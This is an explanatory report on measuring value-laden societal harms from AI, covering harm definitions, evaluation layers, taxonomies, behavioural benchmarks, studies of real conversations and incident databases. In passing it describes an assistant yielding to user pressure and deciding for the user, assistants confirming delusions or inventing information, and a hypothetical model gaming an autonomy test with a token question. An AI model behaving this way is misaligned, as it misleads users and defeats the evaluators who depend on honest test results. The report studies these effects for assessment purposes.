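# Measuring and Assessing Value-Laden Societal Harms from AI Systems

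## What value-laden societal harms are and why they are hard to measure

Value-laden societal harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are setbacks to a group, an institution or society that people can call harms only by making a value judgement. Commonly proposed examples include weaker trust in public institutions and a labour market that keeps shutting out the same people. Researchers, regulators and companies try to assess these effects alongside more familiar faults, such as false or offensive answers, but the methods that find faulty answers mostly don't work for societal harms.

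If a chatbot calls a user an idiot when she asks for help with a tax form, the insult is visible in the transcript. A tester can ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and count the insults. Hardly anyone will dispute that something went wrong.

One possible harm is that a population gradually stops believing genuine recordings. As video generators get better and cheaper, people may get used to the idea that any clip might be synthetic, and increasingly dismiss real footage. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), described genuine videos that people had dismissed as AI, in cases ranging from the carmaker Tesla to the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu. The advantage a liar gains from being able to dismiss true evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. A handful of such cases does not prove that a whole population has changed its habits of belief. Even if it had,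 tests of the video generators would not reveal the change, because the videos people disbelieve were recorded with cameras. It is also debatable whether the change is a harm. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, gives an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If that is roughly right, a good deal of doubt is reasonable.

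### What counts as a harm

At least two definitions of harm are in use. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg and treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including a setback that is not physical, such as the breach of a right. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. The second definition focuses on the people who suffer, but it does not easily cover harms that nobody feels. Smuha gives the example of the justice system, where people who never go to court still have an interest in its integrity but may not notice its decay. The first definition is therefore more useful for societal harms, but it requires judging which setbacks are wrongful, since few people would call it a wrong when a baker loses customers to a better baker.

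A behavioural harm is a harm visible in a system's outputs or actions, which a tester can find by running the system. Examples are an insulting reply and a wrong refusal to answer. Identifying these harms still involves value judgements, since norms about offensive content differ between cultures. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is no "view from nowhere" from which to quantify anything. But two people who disagree about whether a reply is insulting can look at the same reply. With a value-laden societal harm, they may disagree about whether anything has changed, as well as whether the change is bad.

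A societal harm is also more than a harm to many people. Smuha illustrates this with a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour whom the system misidentifies suffers an individual harm, and the sum of these individual harms is a collective harm. The societal harm is the setback to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people the system never scans. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) makes the same distinction for health by listing damage to one person's health under physical harm and damage to public health under societal and cultural harm.

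### From a system to a harm

A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to harm, as distinct from the harm people experience. The distinction comes from system safety engineering, which studies how danger arises from the way parts interact, since a system can hurt someone even when every part works as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to build a chain from a component of an AI system through an attribute, a measure and a hazard to a harm.

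In their example, a program recommends to a bank which loan applicants to approve. The component is the program's output. The attribute, meaning an observable property of that component, is how approvals are distributed across social groups. The measure compares approval rates between the groups. To interpret the result, an assessor needs a criterion, such as that the rates should be equal. If the rates are far apart, the system is in a hazardous state. The harm occurs when the bank turns people away, and the refusals may cause further harm if they reinforce a stereotype about the group.

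The chain from output to harm is short for the insulting chatbot. A tester measures how often the output contains abuse, a high rate is the hazard, and the harm follows directly when a user is humiliated. The chain is much longer for the disbelieved recordings. The hazard might be that convincing fakes are so common that "it's AI" always sounds plausible. Whether the public then ignores evidence also depends on newspapers, courts, fact-checkers, politicians with something to hide, and the habits of millions of viewers, so the outcome could differ between two countries with exactly the same video generators.

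### Where an assessor can look

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer, where most existing tests sit, covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its data. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or come across its output, including whether it works for them, for which of them it works badly, and whether they rely on it too much. The systemic layer covers effects on institutions, markets, culture and the environment. These effects can be local, such as a change in how one clinic provides care after it adopts an AI tool.

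Misinformation is their running example. A capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anybody depends on who reads them, in what application, and whether a label marks them as synthetic, which are questions for the interaction layer. Whether a society's shared knowledge or its trust in the media suffers also depends on its norms about passing on information and whether it has institutions that people accept as authoritative, among other things. So a system could do poorly on the capability test and cause little damage in a society with strong fact-checking, or do well and still cause considerable damage where fact-checking is weak.

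Each layer adds context, but their order is not a ranking, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. The layers also overlap. If an assistant serves some groups of users worse than others, an evaluator will see this at the interaction layer, and it may be an early sign of a wider gap between those groups. Later layers can also influence earlier ones, since society shapes the opinions of the people who label training data, and those opinions shape the system's capabilities.

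Solaiman and colleagues draw a simpler distinction, between what evaluators can test in a base system and what they have to study among people and in society. A base system is a model and its components, such as training data, before it has a fixed application. They list seven categories for base systems: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. They list five for people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

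A laboratory result can warn of a societal harm. For example, an evaluator can establish in the laboratory that a model works best in English. Deploying that model in a region where most people speak another language gives them a reason to switch to English and shuts out those who can't. Solaiman and colleagues classify this as the imposition of norms and values, one form of concentrated authority. How many people switch, and what happens to the other language, depends on where and how the model is deployed.

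### Five types of harm

An assessor can use the layers to decide where to look, but also needs to know which harms to look for. The most useful short list comes from Shelby and colleagues, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research, and grouped the harms they found into five types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
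| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from some groups | A program that matches candidates with employers puts men's CVs first |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A man uses the app connected to his former partner's car to follow her |
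| Societal | Systems destabilise social institutions or deepen inequality on a large scale | Automated accounts give the illusion of broad agreement and sway votes |

The societal type covers harms to information, culture, politics and civic life, the economy and the environment. Shelby and colleagues describe these harms as often indirect and downstream, with no single incident or faulty behaviour as their source. Most value-laden societal harms are of this type, but the types overlap, and harms of the other four types can add up to societal ones. For example, a hiring program that favours men denies jobs to individual women, and if enough employers use it for enough years, it also changes who holds which jobs across the country.

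### An invented employment service

An invented example, with made-up figures throughout, makes the difficulties easier to see. A public employment service adopts an AI assistant that advises jobseekers, drafts their applications and ranks them for employers, and 200,000 people use the service in a year.

The assistant may also harm trust in the service as an institution. Caseworkers with a long queue may approve the assistant's rankings without properly checking them. Smuha sees this danger in public decision-making generally, because officials may lack the knowledge to review an AI system's result and backlogs make a thorough review look like a delay. If jobseekers conclude that nobody at the service answers for its decisions, they may stop believing that it treats people on their merits, and so may neighbours who have never used it.

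The possible cultural harm is that people's writing becomes more alike. The assistant drafts letters in one brisk, self-promoting style, so applicants who would have written modestly, or by the conventions of their region or community, stop doing so. Over time, letters written in those ways start to look odd to employers.

The ranking might affect distribution by placing jobseekers over 55 slightly lower at every employer in the country. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats such effects as a matter of societal fairness, which concerns how many AI-assisted decisions together reshape inequality across a population over the long term.

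### Why these harms are hard to measure

One difficulty is that people disagree about the concepts. They can disagree about whether a fall in trust is a loss when the assistant often gives bad advice, because some want jobseekers to have confidence in the service and others want them to have only as much as it deserves. They also disagree about the uniform letters, since someone who never learned to write an application now has a decent one and may not miss the variety. Philosophers of science have long argued over concepts that describe and evaluate at once. Because of such disagreement, two careful assessors can measure different things under the name "trust". This need not stop all measurement, and Smuha points out that even something as abstract as the rule of law breaks down into more concrete elements.

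Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions and become clear only at the level of the system. Suppose the ranking cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. She couldn't detect that from her own applications, but if 30,000 jobseekers over 55 each send ten applications in a year, together they lose 3,000 interviews (all of these numbers are invented). The damage to each person also looks trivial next to the cost of a legal challenge, so nobody brings one, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. Other effects, such as sameness among letters, exist only across many letters and can't be found in any single one.

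Delay also makes societal harms harder to measure. Smuha expects them to appear later than harms to individuals, and to come more from repeated, widespread use than from any single use. The service's first annual review might well find no harm. An older jobseeker who misses out on a few interviews stays unemployed a little longer, and the longer gap in her record lowers her next ranking. This effect compounds over years, during which the assistant itself has probably changed several times.

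By then, a recession, a pension reform or employers' own software could also explain why older people are out of work. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" among the components of one AI system, among the staff of the organisation that uses it, and across the network of organisations that use similar systems. Any of them can contribute to the harm without being the cause. Often nobody has broken a rule. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from the Swedish trade agency, describes the effects it studies, which come from entirely lawful AI systems, as gradual, cumulative and diffuse, and therefore hard to tie to a specific actor or legal breach.

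Finally, an assessor needs a baseline to compare the result with. One kind is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe that, and the past is a poor substitute because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, existing AI and social media have already influenced society and the way people perceive it. The other kind is a standard of how things ought to be. Weidinger and colleagues observe that every evaluation ends with a judgement against such a standard, such as whether a system is "fair" or "safe enough". The ideal rate of abusive replies is presumably close to zero, but nobody has established the ideal level of public trust in recordings or the right amount of variety in job applications.

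### Where values enter

Values enter an assessment at three points, the first of which is the definition of harm. If the employment service defines harm as lost interviews, its assessors will count interviews and miss the disappearance of regional ways of writing, however carefully they count. Legislation does not necessarily provide a definition for them. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) finds more than 29 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act, and remarks that a suitable definition has proved difficult to give.

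Values enter again through the weights, when assessors combine harms to different people. *Quantifying Harm* argues that even a plain sum assumes that one person's harm of 1 should count the same as another person's harm of 1. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the ranking gets 900 jobseekers into work one week sooner and keeps 100 others out of work eight weeks longer. That is 900 weeks gained and 800 lost, a net benefit of 100 weeks. Now suppose the 100 had already been unemployed for years, and the assessors decide that each further week should count one and a half times for them. The outcomes are the same, but the loss now counts as 1,200 weeks and the net benefit becomes a net harm of 300.

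The last point is the threshold, the value at which an assessor must act or call a harm unacceptable. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a rule of thumb for discrimination, that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. They class it among the judgement calls and heuristics that practitioners use because exact equality is rarely feasible. If the assistant shortlisted 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio would be 84%, which passes at a threshold of 80% but fails at 90%. If 100,000 women used the service each year, 8,000 fewer of them would be shortlisted than at the men's rate, and an assessor applying the 80% rule would have no reason to act.

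## What tests of system behaviour capture and what they miss

The 80% rule at least gives an assessor a figure to compare a result with, but most published measures of whether an AI system is ethical do not include one. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 such measures from 257 computing papers and also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a system's parts to a harm that users experienced.

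### What existing measures cover

The team searched two large databases of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023 that proposed a way to check an AI system against one of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness or dignity. They added some influential older papers and some that experts suggested, and stopped collecting in February 2024. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures, and the lead author then coded most of the rest. Google funded the study, and two of the five authors worked there.

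Of the 791 measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% assess its output, with some counted under both. Only a quarter assess how users interact with the output. Nearly half concern fairness, and these usually compare outcomes or errors between groups.

The team linked 205 measures to harms to social systems, but all of them concern either the environment or the loss of information, and none concerns cultural, socio-economic or political harm. Most of them test whether people can understand a system. One, for example, hides the features that an explanation has marked as important and records how far the model's performance drops. This is a sensible way to check an explanation, but it does not measure what a society knows.

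Another measure in the collection gives the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain hurtful words, but does not show who reads them or how those readers react. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) have a stated criterion for interpreting the result, mostly some form of equality between groups. Only a few papers, all of which track energy use or emissions, discuss how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

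These findings describe the measures used in computing research. Economists were studying wages and political scientists were studying trust long before chatbots existed, and a search for AI ethics measures in computing databases would miss most of that work. The collection also includes little of the research that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Capability tests also dominated an older count. Weidinger and Isaac's *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (2023) sorted the safety evaluations that their team at Google DeepMind had found into three layers: 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Many of the evaluations also defined harm narrowly, typically reducing the misrepresentation of social groups to the link between gender and occupation. The team's full review of more than 200 evaluations, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation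 of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), called the neglect of people and surroundings a "context gap". The percentages are now three years old, so they are weak evidence of the balance today.

### What developers publish

A measure is useful to the public only if someone applies it and publishes the result. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined what developers and outsiders report about foundation models, general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular use. They read 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked for the seven categories of social impact that Solaiman and colleagues list for base systems, from bias to the labour of data workers.

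The team scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. On bias, for example, a report that doesn't mention the topic gets 0, and one that only states that the model can be biased gets 1. A report that gives a result on a named test gets 2, and one that describes the method in enough detail for a reader to understand the result gets 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

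Part of that gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. They searched for outside evaluations on these topics, so nearly all the ones they found would contain a result, but they included developers' reports whether or not those covered the topics. The figure for developers is still strikingly low. Only 8% of their reports covered the labour of data workers and content moderators, and reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported on bias in good detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't find out how many people labelled its data, or in which countries, unless the developer tells them.

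The scores measure how detailed the reporting is, so a flawed test can earn a 3 if the developer describes it well. The study also leaves out the categories for people and society, because those effects depend on how someone deploys the model. A developer could therefore get full marks in all seven categories even if nobody knows how its model affects a labour market.

### How a concern becomes a score

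Some newer tests try to get closer to the effects on people by using behavioural proxies. A behavioural proxy is something a system does that testers measure in place of a harm that is hard to observe. The broadest attempt so far, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), tested ten models on 809 metrics drawn from 26 sets of tests. One of its examples, about a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course, shows how each step of the procedure works.

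It starts with an expert's concern, in this case that assistants make decisions people ought to make for themselves. The expert defines the idea, cites evidence that it matters for people's wellbeing, and describes users and situations in which the problem might arise. Many concerns also came from existing tests.

A language model then turns the concern into a draft metric, which the team's own experts revise. Each metric describes a behaviour that someone could spot in a conversation. For the undecided learner, the behaviour is inviting the user to weigh the options by their own interests and priorities. This is one of 460 metrics for desirable behaviours, which a model must show to pass. Another 349 metrics cover undesirable behaviours, which it must avoid.

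A second language model writes three scenarios for every metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. That makes 4,854 scenarios, and testing ten models on them produces 48,540 conversations.

A third model plays the user for up to six exchanges, with secret instructions to provoke a failure. Playing a learner, it asks the assistant to just choose a course. In the third message, it might mention that enrolment is about to close, to push the assistant towards a straight answer.

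Finally, a fourth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges from the whole conversation whether the behaviour occurred. The assistant has to invite the learner to do some of the thinking, so a neat comparison of the two courses would not be enough. The tested model's score is the share of conversations it passes.

Overall, the ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models differed far more in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour than in how often they showed desirable behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided it 29.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 68.4%.

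Even Terra gave in to pressure from one simulated user, who was torn between a secure but stagnant job and an offer that meant moving away from family. Terra first suggested a way to compare the two. When the user grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, it replied "Turn down this offer", and it returned to the trade-offs only when the user challenged the change. ImpactBench counts this as the assistant taking over the user's decision, but someone who has thought about a job offer for a week and wants a blunt second opinion may see it as good service. The metric's definition determines in advance which of these views the score reflects.

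### How far to trust the scores

The judge is fairly consistent. Given the same 240 conversations three times, it reached the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of cases. To check its accuracy, the team asked 19 outside experts to assess a sample covering 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, or two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

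The experts often disagreed. On the four metrics that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same answer 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric. Agreement was lowest on whether an assistant had helped a learner work towards an answer. More accurate judging can't remove that kind of disagreement, because the experts differ over what counts as good help. They also judged the example conversations to be a proper test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten.

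GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, was also one of the ten models tested. It ranked second on both desirable and undesirable behaviours, just behind Terra, a model from the same family. It may deserve that ranking, but a judge biased towards its own style would produce the same result. On one set of metrics, about intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every test for undesirable behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend auditing the scoring rules and verdicts before attributing the failures to the models, which seems right because a test that every model always fails may be faulty.

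The failure rates also don't measure how often systems fail in everyday use. The team's reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled, which is more than most people apply when choosing a course. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure proxies, and that passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Most of their "social outcomes" concern an individual's relationships, rights and identity, and they list democratic participation and the civic information environment among the areas that future metrics should cover.

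Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The formula that combines the four ratings rises steeply, so a reply rated 0.2 on all four gets a risk score of about 0.9, and one rated 0.9 on all four gets about 9.2. The main result is each model's average risk score over its worst 5% of prompts, which ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Ranking the models by their average over all prompts gives almost the same order, with only second and third place swapped.

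These scores have no unit outside the test, so a model that scores 8 doesn't necessarily do twice the damage of one that scores 4. A model can also score well by refusing to answer. Abhishek and colleagues themselves warn against reading the scores as calibrated measures of societal impact.

### What happens in real conversations

Simulated users can't show how often a problem arises in ordinary use, but records of real conversations can give some idea. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for disempowerment, which it defines through three conditions: a person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values.

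Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, a hazard in the sense used here. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on three scales, each running from none to severe.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant lets a small factual error pass | It goes along with a doubtful belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
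| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user regularly lets it decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user asks for advice on minor decisions | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The rate was 0.076% for reality distortion, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Action distortion was the least common of the three types, at 1 in 6,000 according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Value judgement distortion fell between the two. Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people discussed personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1%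 of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the assistant wrote. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. They think these rates are probably a lower bound, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

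Rating errors could instead make the 0.076% too high. In a validation exercise, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" and "moderate" as a match. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms matter. If the model wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe (an invented rate), those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise estimates.

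The most useful finding for choosing proxies comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. So were those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval dropped well below average only where users had made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, which they often noticed and regretted. User satisfaction is easy to measure, but it can be higher in harmful conversations when users don't notice the harm.

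Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

Even an accurate count of conversations that may harm users would not show whether society is harmed. In the study's illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. Smuha calls such a large number of possible harms to individuals a collective harm. It might also weaken something people share, such as a common basis of fact for public debate, but that depends on whether those users come to believe the same false things and whether anyone else listens to them. The study looks at each conversation in isolation and can't follow a user from one day to the next.

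### The case for testing behaviour

Behavioural tests are still useful despite these limits. A developer can run them before release, when the model is still easy to change, whereas a shift in public trust may take years to appear. Anyone can repeat the tests, and when a new version of a model comes out, testers can run the same scenarios and compare the results. It is also fairly easy to tell what caused a difference in results, because little besides the model changes when two models face the same scenario.

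Some results also justify action without evidence about society. Suppose the invented employment service gives its assistant pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and the assistant ranks the older applicant four places lower on average. The service doesn't need a study of the national labour market to decide it should fix this.

A test of how a hiring system ranks candidates doesn't show how much harm the ranking causes. Consider a hypothetical system that moves some candidates down four places. In a small town, employers might receive lists of six candidates and interview all of them, so nobody would lose an interview. In a city, employers might receive eighty names and call only the first ten, so some people would miss an interview every time because of the same drop. The test result would be identical in both places. To estimate the harm from the test score, an assessor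 also needs to know how employers use the list, which evaluators usually assume.

Under this assumption, a system can also score well while causing harm. Each of the assistant's increasingly uniform letters could pass a test for honesty, tone and grammar. A test that compared a thousand letters would detect the sameness, but would not show whether it had changed what employers expect.

A bad score is a reason to investigate the system and often to repair it, but a good score is only weak evidence that no societal harm will follow, especially if the test never covered the relevant institution or market.

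### What would validate a proxy

Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the concept it is said to measure, for a given purpose. It takes several forms, but a proxy for social harm most needs evidence that it correlates with the harm. Agreement between an AI judge and human experts doesn't provide this evidence, because it shows only that both recognise the same behaviour.

Researchers could first check whether models that fail in simulated conversations also fail in real ones. This is feasible now because Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants. If several companies did so, researchers could compare how the models rank in real use with how they rank on ImpactBench's tests of user autonomy. A poor match would mean that the tests under simulated pressure measure something other than everyday behaviour.

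Researchers would then need to follow people over time and measure the outcome separately from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of real disempowerment were more common when users were vulnerable or treated the assistant as an authority. But the same model judged all of these from the same transcript, so an emotional conversation could have raised every rating at once. Asking users three months later whether they still held the belief or stood by the decision would provide much better evidence.

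The most convincing evidence would come from changing the behaviour and seeing whether the outcome changes too. The employment service could randomly give 20 of 40 offices a version of the assistant that asks jobseekers what they want before recommending anything, and give the other 20 a version that recommends jobs straight away. Say the first version passes 80% of tests for supporting autonomy and the second passes 30%. After a year, the service would compare how many people had already left the jobs they found, and how much jobseekers and their neighbours trusted the service. These figures are invented too, but the design is realistic. It assigns whole offices because people talk to each other, so mixing both versions in one office would blur the effect on local trust.

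If the two groups of offices differed clearly, the service would have grounds to use the test score as an early warning for those outcomes. If they didn't, the test might be a bad proxy, or 40 offices might be too few to reveal a modest effect. The service would therefore have to work out beforehand how small a difference it could detect.

A positive result would hold for this service and these versions of the assistant, but jobseekers in another country might react differently to an assistant that keeps asking questions. Developers might also train their models to pass the test, and an assistant could learn to ask "What matters most to you?" and then recommend the same job whatever the answer. The score would rise without giving jobseekers any more say, so researchers would have to check the link again whenever developers began to optimise for the score.

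## Finding the harms through taxonomies, incident records and foresight

The employment service could plan that trial only because someone had already considered that jobseekers might lose their say in which jobs they apply for. If a harm isn't on the assessors' list, nobody will find or validate a proxy for it. Assessors can draft a first list before they speak to the people affected, using existing taxonomies of harms, records of past harms, and foresight methods for imagining harms that haven't happened yet.

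### Taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository is probably the broadest starting point. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*). An assessor checks a description of the planned system against each subdomain and notes which could apply. The frameworks covered only eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so an assessor who relied on a single framework would typically miss two thirds of them.

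In the employment service, the assistant might rank older people lower, which clearly falls under unfair discrimination. The increasingly uniform letters fit under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which includes cultural homogenisation. Loss of trust in the service has no subdomain of its own. The closest is lack of transparency, which can lead to mistrust, but jobseekers could also lose trust in a ranking that the service explains well.

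The repository has other gaps. When the team sorted the risks by cause, it left out some that were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", but many societal harms first appear in this vague form. The team also excluded sources that weren't in English and frameworks limited to one sector, so the repository would not include a framework written only for employment services. It gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, and the team hasn't tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk consistently.

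An assessor also needs to decide whether a particular case counts as an AI harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out a framework with four elements: an entity, a harm that the entity experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI needn't be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance, so the framework does not count the crash as an AI harm.

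The framework separates tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harms, such as loss of trust. Annotators who applied it to real cases disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it distressed the fans or the referee.

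Hoffmann and Frase then adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. They recorded only three groups of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They chose these partly because they were relatively easy to assess. The general framework also includes loss of trust, but the version they applied to the database does not.

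The two taxonomies can sort the same case differently. In 2018, journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority, using a risk prediction system, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The CSET entries for debt and nationality below follow Hoffmann and Frase, and the others are based on each taxonomy's definitions.

| Part of the case | CSET framework | MIT repository |
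|---|---|---|
| Families lose benefits and fall into debt | Tangible harm: financial loss | No separate category for lost money |
| The system treats a second nationality as a sign of risk | Intangible harm: differential treatment | Unfair discrimination |
| The system accuses innocent families | Behaviour that caused the harm, not a harm in itself | Lack of capability or robustness |
| The public may trust the tax authority less | Intangible harm: loss of trust | No separate category |

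Someone counting financial losses would find the Dutch case with the CSET framework but could easily miss it in the repository, which mixes harms with hazards. Under Shelby and colleagues' five types, the lost benefits would instead be an allocative harm. Going through at least two taxonomies is therefore worthwhile, one organised by what people lose and one by what goes wrong.

### Incident records

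Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system contributed to harm. An assessor can search them for systems similar to the planned one. Newer tools help with this search. *RiskLens* (2026), for example, compares a product with past incidents on technical, operational and user-facing attributes, then ranks the incidents. This produces a list of harms that similar systems have already contributed to, which managers will find hard to dismiss as speculation.

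The largest recent study of these records, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), also examined whether companies had warned of the harms. It combined three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It then compared these with 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must disclose in these filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so the filings might also be a source for an assessor's list.

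The team labelled both the incidents and the risks in the filings with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, or risk types. If Alphabet warned of harmful content in a filing and its Gemini chatbot later told a student to die, the team counted that as a match. For 1,901 incidents, the team had filings from both before and after the event. Companies disclosed the risk type both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven. In the other 950, about half the total, they never disclosed it.

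Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as false information or a malfunctioning car, but only 2% of what the team calls social system harms. These are damage to the information ecosystem, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. In one undisclosed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The undisclosed share of system failures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. The undisclosed share of social system harms was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

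Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is financial. A victim of discrimination can sue, but hardly anyone has a legal claim over a polluted information environment, so the harm never becomes a risk to investors. This is plausible, but the study did not measure what incidents cost the companies, so some social system harms may have been expensive and still gone unreported.

The 2% figure also depends on how closely a filing must match an incident. The team tried two looser rules.

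| What the filing must mention | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk type in the same domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The strict rule seems the fairest because, under the looser ones, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about society's shared information. The gap remains under all three rules but is much smaller under the loosest.

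The 2% covers only the team's group of social system harms. That group leaves out employment and inequality, a risk type that companies failed to disclose in 55–64% of incidents, and the devaluation of human work and culture, which they failed to disclose in 30–42%. An assessor can therefore find something about jobs and culture in company filings, but almost nothing about public information or power. The sample is also narrow, since five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the Commission.

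### Why databases miss slow harms

Allmendinger and colleagues also assigned each incident to one of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers, according to where the harm first arose. An incident belongs to the capability layer if a wrong output harmed the person it concerned, and to the human interaction layer if someone used a working system to harm another person. All other incidents belong to the systemic layer, including those whose harm exists only in aggregate.

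Each incident is assigned to only one layer. If a biased ranking first denies one woman an interview and eventually changes who works in a whole industry, the incident stays in the capability layer. This rule probably lowers the share of matched incidents classed as systemic, which is only about 17%.

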